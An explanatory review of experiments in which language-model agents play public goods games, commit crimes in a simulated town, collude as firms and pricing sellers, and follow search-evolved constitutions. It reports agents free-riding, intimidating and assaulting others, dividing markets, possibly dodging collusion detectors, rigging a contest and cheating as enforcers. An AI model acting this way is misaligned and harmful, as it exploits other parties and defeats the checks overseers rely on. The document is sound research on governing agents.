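People often come to prefer institutions that can punish them. In a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, participants in a public goods game chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Many avoided the group with sanctions at first, but about 93% had joined it by the end. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, repeated the experiment with seven copies of a language model over 15 rounds.

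In each round, an agent chose a group and decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into that group's pot, which grew by a factor of 1.6. Members of the group with sanctions could then spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent gave the recipient one token as a reward or took away three as a punishment. If all seven agents are in one group, each contributed token returns 1.6 ÷ 7 = 0.23 to the contributor, so withholding it gains 0.77. One punishment token therefore cancels the gain from withholding almost four.

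| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| People, 2006 | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48% |
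| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% |

The five rows at the bottom are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and all contributed less than the other models. The o1-mini agents often explained that giving nothing would maximise their own payoff. Reasoning itself may not have caused the difference, because the two sets of models also differ in their training. o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort, although the highest setting was run only once.

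The models also enforced cooperation differently from people. Human players punished 1.66 times for every reward, while every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished. Cooperation among agents that seldom punish may break down if a determined free rider joins, as the greedy newcomer in GovSim suggests.

### Blocking harmful acts and punishing them

The original Emergence World had laws and a police station, but reporting a crime there had no effect. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, rebuilt the town in November 2026 to test the effect of enforcement. The town's software was not public, so they worked from its published prompts and logs, and adjusted their version until it turned violent without enforcement. They completed 79 main runs, each with ten agents and lasting two or three game days. All the agents used a Grok model,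 because the original Grok town had been the most violent.

The three authors designed the enforcement system they were testing, so they had a stake in the result. To limit bias, they registered their hypotheses and methods before each study and published every run.

One arrangement blocked harmful acts before they took effect. In two others, agents could report a crime afterwards, and the software fined the offender if the report was proved. In one of these, proof depended on chance, at rates taken from Australian police statistics, while in the other a permanent record proved every genuine report. The table gives totals for five runs of each arrangement.

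| Arrangement | Crimes |
|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 |
| Sanctions, uncertain proof | 267 |
| Sanctions, certain proof | 260 |
| Blocking | 0 |

Across the studies, blocking stopped 341 attempts and brought crime to zero in all 18 runs that used it. This is almost true by definition, since a blocked act cannot happen. The result for sanctions is more informative, though the first test was poor because agents could report crimes only at the police station, and few went there. Individual runs also varied widely, from 2 to 123 crimes when proof was certain.

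In a further study, agents could report crimes from anywhere, and they reported about a third of them. When proof was certain, the record proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% when it was uncertain, and total crime fell from 154 to 118. One agent, Anchor, committed 86% of the crimes across both conditions and received 54 of the 57 sanctions, but its behaviour did not change. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one game hour. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. Crimes by agents other than Anchor fell from 28 under uncertain proof to 11 under certain proof. Certain proof may have deterred some of these agents, but the prompts also told agents how certain the proof was, which could have had the same effect.

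Anchor's instructions told it to provoke conflict, so it had a reason to continue whatever the cost. The penalties were also too small. Intimidating another agent gained the offender 80 points of influence, and a proven report cost it 210. With a third of crimes reported, the expected cost was

0.33 × 210 ≈ 69

under certain proof and about 34 under uncertain proof. Crime therefore still paid. With certain proof, the penalty would have exceeded the gain if agents had reported more than 38% of crimes, and with uncertain proof, more than 78%. The experiment shows that these sanctions did not deter Anchor, but not that larger or more frequent ones would fail.

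Blocking harmful acts in software also has limits. When the software allowed a fixed number of each crime, agents in one run used up the intimidation quota and moved on to punching, so a ban must cover every harmful act. Software that can block theft still cannot reliably judge whether a permitted message is a lie or a threat.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) provides independent evidence for preventing cheating rather than punishing it. In its simulated marketplace, 18 self-interested DeepSeek-V3 agents bartered goods under eight arrangements. Agents could take a partner's goods without delivering their own. The best arrangement used a mediator that either completed both sides of a trade or cancelled it, under rules that the agents proposed and voted on. It outperformed a system in which agents had to pay to punish cheats. Ng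 and Shen then wrote six successive sets of instructions for agents that tried to wreck the market. The most damaging set reduced honest agents' gains by 13.3% but did not stop trade.

### Rules against collusion

Software cannot simply block collusion, because a high price or a low output is not wrong in itself. An authority has to infer collusion from a pattern of prices or outputs and then make it unprofitable. As with fines in the public goods game, the expected penalty must at least equal the gain.

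*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared enforced penalties with a written ban on collusion. Two firms run by language models repeatedly chose how much of two products to make, and often divided the market so that each dominated one product. The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the two firms used either the same model or different ones. There were three conditions, each with 90 runs: no rules, a ban on collusion added to the agents' instructions, and a published scale of penalties that was enforced.

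The enforcement software checked for signs of market division. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of a round's profit, and suspended a firm only as a last resort. Firms that returned to competition could regain good standing. These rising penalties resemble those in the long-lasting institutions Ostrom studied, but the firms had no part in setting them.

Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44% with the written ban and 6% with enforcement. The difference between the ban and no rules was small and inconsistent, and GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with the ban than without it. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. Under enforcement, firms received 427 fines and 303 warnings in 90 runs, so publishing the rules was not enough to make them compete from the start.

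The scoring somewhat overstates this result, because the software detected collusion partly by the same measures of specialisation and concentration that the researchers used to judge the outcome. Firms could have learned to avoid the measured pattern while restricting competition in another way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage this. Profits fell by 16%, but fines caused part of that drop.

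*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* reports a smaller test in which two DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers set prices for 300 rounds. It measures collusion as

(average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

so 0 is the competitive level and 1 is what a single owner of both firms would charge. The competitive price was 1.473 and the monopoly price 1.925. Sellers whose instructions warned against undermining profitability charged 1.730, which gives 0.57.

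| Measure | Collusion score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 0.24 |
| Penalty that grows with past overcharging | 0.08 |
| A third seller with random prices near the competitive level | −0.37 |

The penalty followed a 2005 model by the economist Joseph Harrington. In that model, damages that grow with the overcharge lower a cartel's long-run price, but a fixed fine does not, because it stays the same however much the firms overcharge. The sellers did not know the formula and saw only their reduced profits. Adding a third seller had the largest effect, but this increased competition rather than enforcing a rule, and its score uses a different competitive price. The exact scores are uncertain because the experiment used one model and seven runs for each measure. The warning worked better here than the written ban did in "Institutional AI", but in both experiments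 changing profits had a larger effect than words alone.

### Constitutions improved by search

A written rule can still help when agents want to cooperate but do not know how. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, used a language model to improve such rules by trial and error. Six agents on a small grid gathered materials for two building projects, and every ten turns the program removed the one that had contributed least. The researchers scored each constitution as

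0.5 × progress + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

With four removals, the highest possible score was 0.6. The search started with a set of constitutions, tested each in two games, and had the model rewrite the better ones, for up to 30 rounds.

A constitution that told agents to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249, one written by Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.332, and the best one from the search scored 0.556. The best one's first rule was to deposit needed materials immediately. Agents spent 62% of their actions on social activity, such as sending messages, under the first constitution but 0.9% under the best one, because each agent could predict what the others would do.

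The comparison favours the search, which received repeated feedback from the game. Claude had one attempt, and the prompt printed in the paper describes the game but not the scoring formula. The researchers also did not test whether the rules would work elsewhere, and "Deposit first" is good advice for this game more than a general principle of government.

The same method can improve rules for exploiting others. Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, alternately evolved one constitution for three cooperators and another for three free riders. After 30 rounds both groups scored about 0.78, and the free riders had learned to survive the cooperators' punishment. When the search instead rewarded the free riders only for lowering the cooperators' score, the cooperators scored about 0.2. A designer who relies on search therefore needs to test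 the resulting rules against opponents whose rules also come from search.

### Identity, records and the law

Simulation software tracks which agent did what, but on the internet an agent can act under several names, or return under a new one after a ban. This makes it hard to meet Ostrom's first condition, knowing who belongs to the group. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes a remedy. As Hyland-Wood and colleagues summarise it, training an agent well cannot reassure the other parties it deals with, so they need shared systems outside any one agent. These systems would attribute actions to agents, let agents make binding commitments, and allow people to report incidents and reverse harmful actions. If an agent's identity can also be traced to a person or company, a court can hold that owner liable.

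Nenad Tomašev and colleagues make a related proposal in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), to confine transactions between agents to markets partly or wholly separate from the human economy. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the proposal combines incentives for good behaviour with lasting identities, activity records that nobody can alter, and contracts that software can check. Separating the markets could stop a failure among agents from spreading, but a market cut off from the human economy would also be less useful to the agents' owners.

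Existing competition law is poorly suited to agents that set prices independently. In the United States and the European Union it mainly forbids agreements between competitors, and algorithms blur the line between an agreement and similar behaviour. California's AB 325, passed in 2025, forbids firms to use or distribute a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or to coerce others into following its prices. New York passed a law the same year against setting rents with software that combines several landlords' data. Both laws target software that links competitors, but two sellers whose separate agents keep prices high to avoid a price war may have made no agreement and shared no data.

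### Who sets the rules and who enforces them

Researchers wrote the rules in nearly all these experiments, whereas users could change the rules in the lasting institutions Ostrom studied. Letting agents vote would bring the experiments closer to those institutions, but agents may choose rules that suit themselves. In the Anthropic experiment cited by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, some agents with conflicting tasks in a shared codebase settled their dispute with a performance contest, and the eventual winner had chosen measures that favoured itself. Votes among agents, like contracts, also leave outsiders unprotected, so people affected by the agents need some say in the rules.

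Hyland-Wood and colleagues also used the rebuilt town to test what happens when the enforcer cheats. They divided the agents among three organisations, one of which ran the enforcement system. When that organisation was honest, nobody committed a crime. When it cheated, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes and upheld none of the 42 complaints against them. It also filed 55 false reports against agents of the other organisations and punished an innocent agent each time. The same tricks failed when every organisation checked the others' actions and kept its own copy of the records.

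The researchers had scripted the cheating and designed the remedy to stop it, so these figures mainly confirm that the system worked as intended. The agents' reaction was less predictable. The victims filed more complaints on the second day than on the first, though none had succeeded. Ostrom's users could replace a bad monitor, but no agent here proposed removing a member of the cheating organisation within the two days.

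It is also uncertain whether penalties designed for people will deter agents. *Law in Silico*, a 2025 study that Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite, found less simulated crime when agents expected harsher punishment. Fines also reduced collusion among firms instructed to maximise profit. Anchor's instructions, however, rewarded conflict, and being reported gave it more conflict. The difference suggests that a sanction works when it takes away something an agent has been told to pursue. An outside authority usually cannot see those instructions, which is a reason to penalise the owner as well. An owner who had to pay Anchor's fines could have changed the agent's instructions, which Anchor could not do itself.
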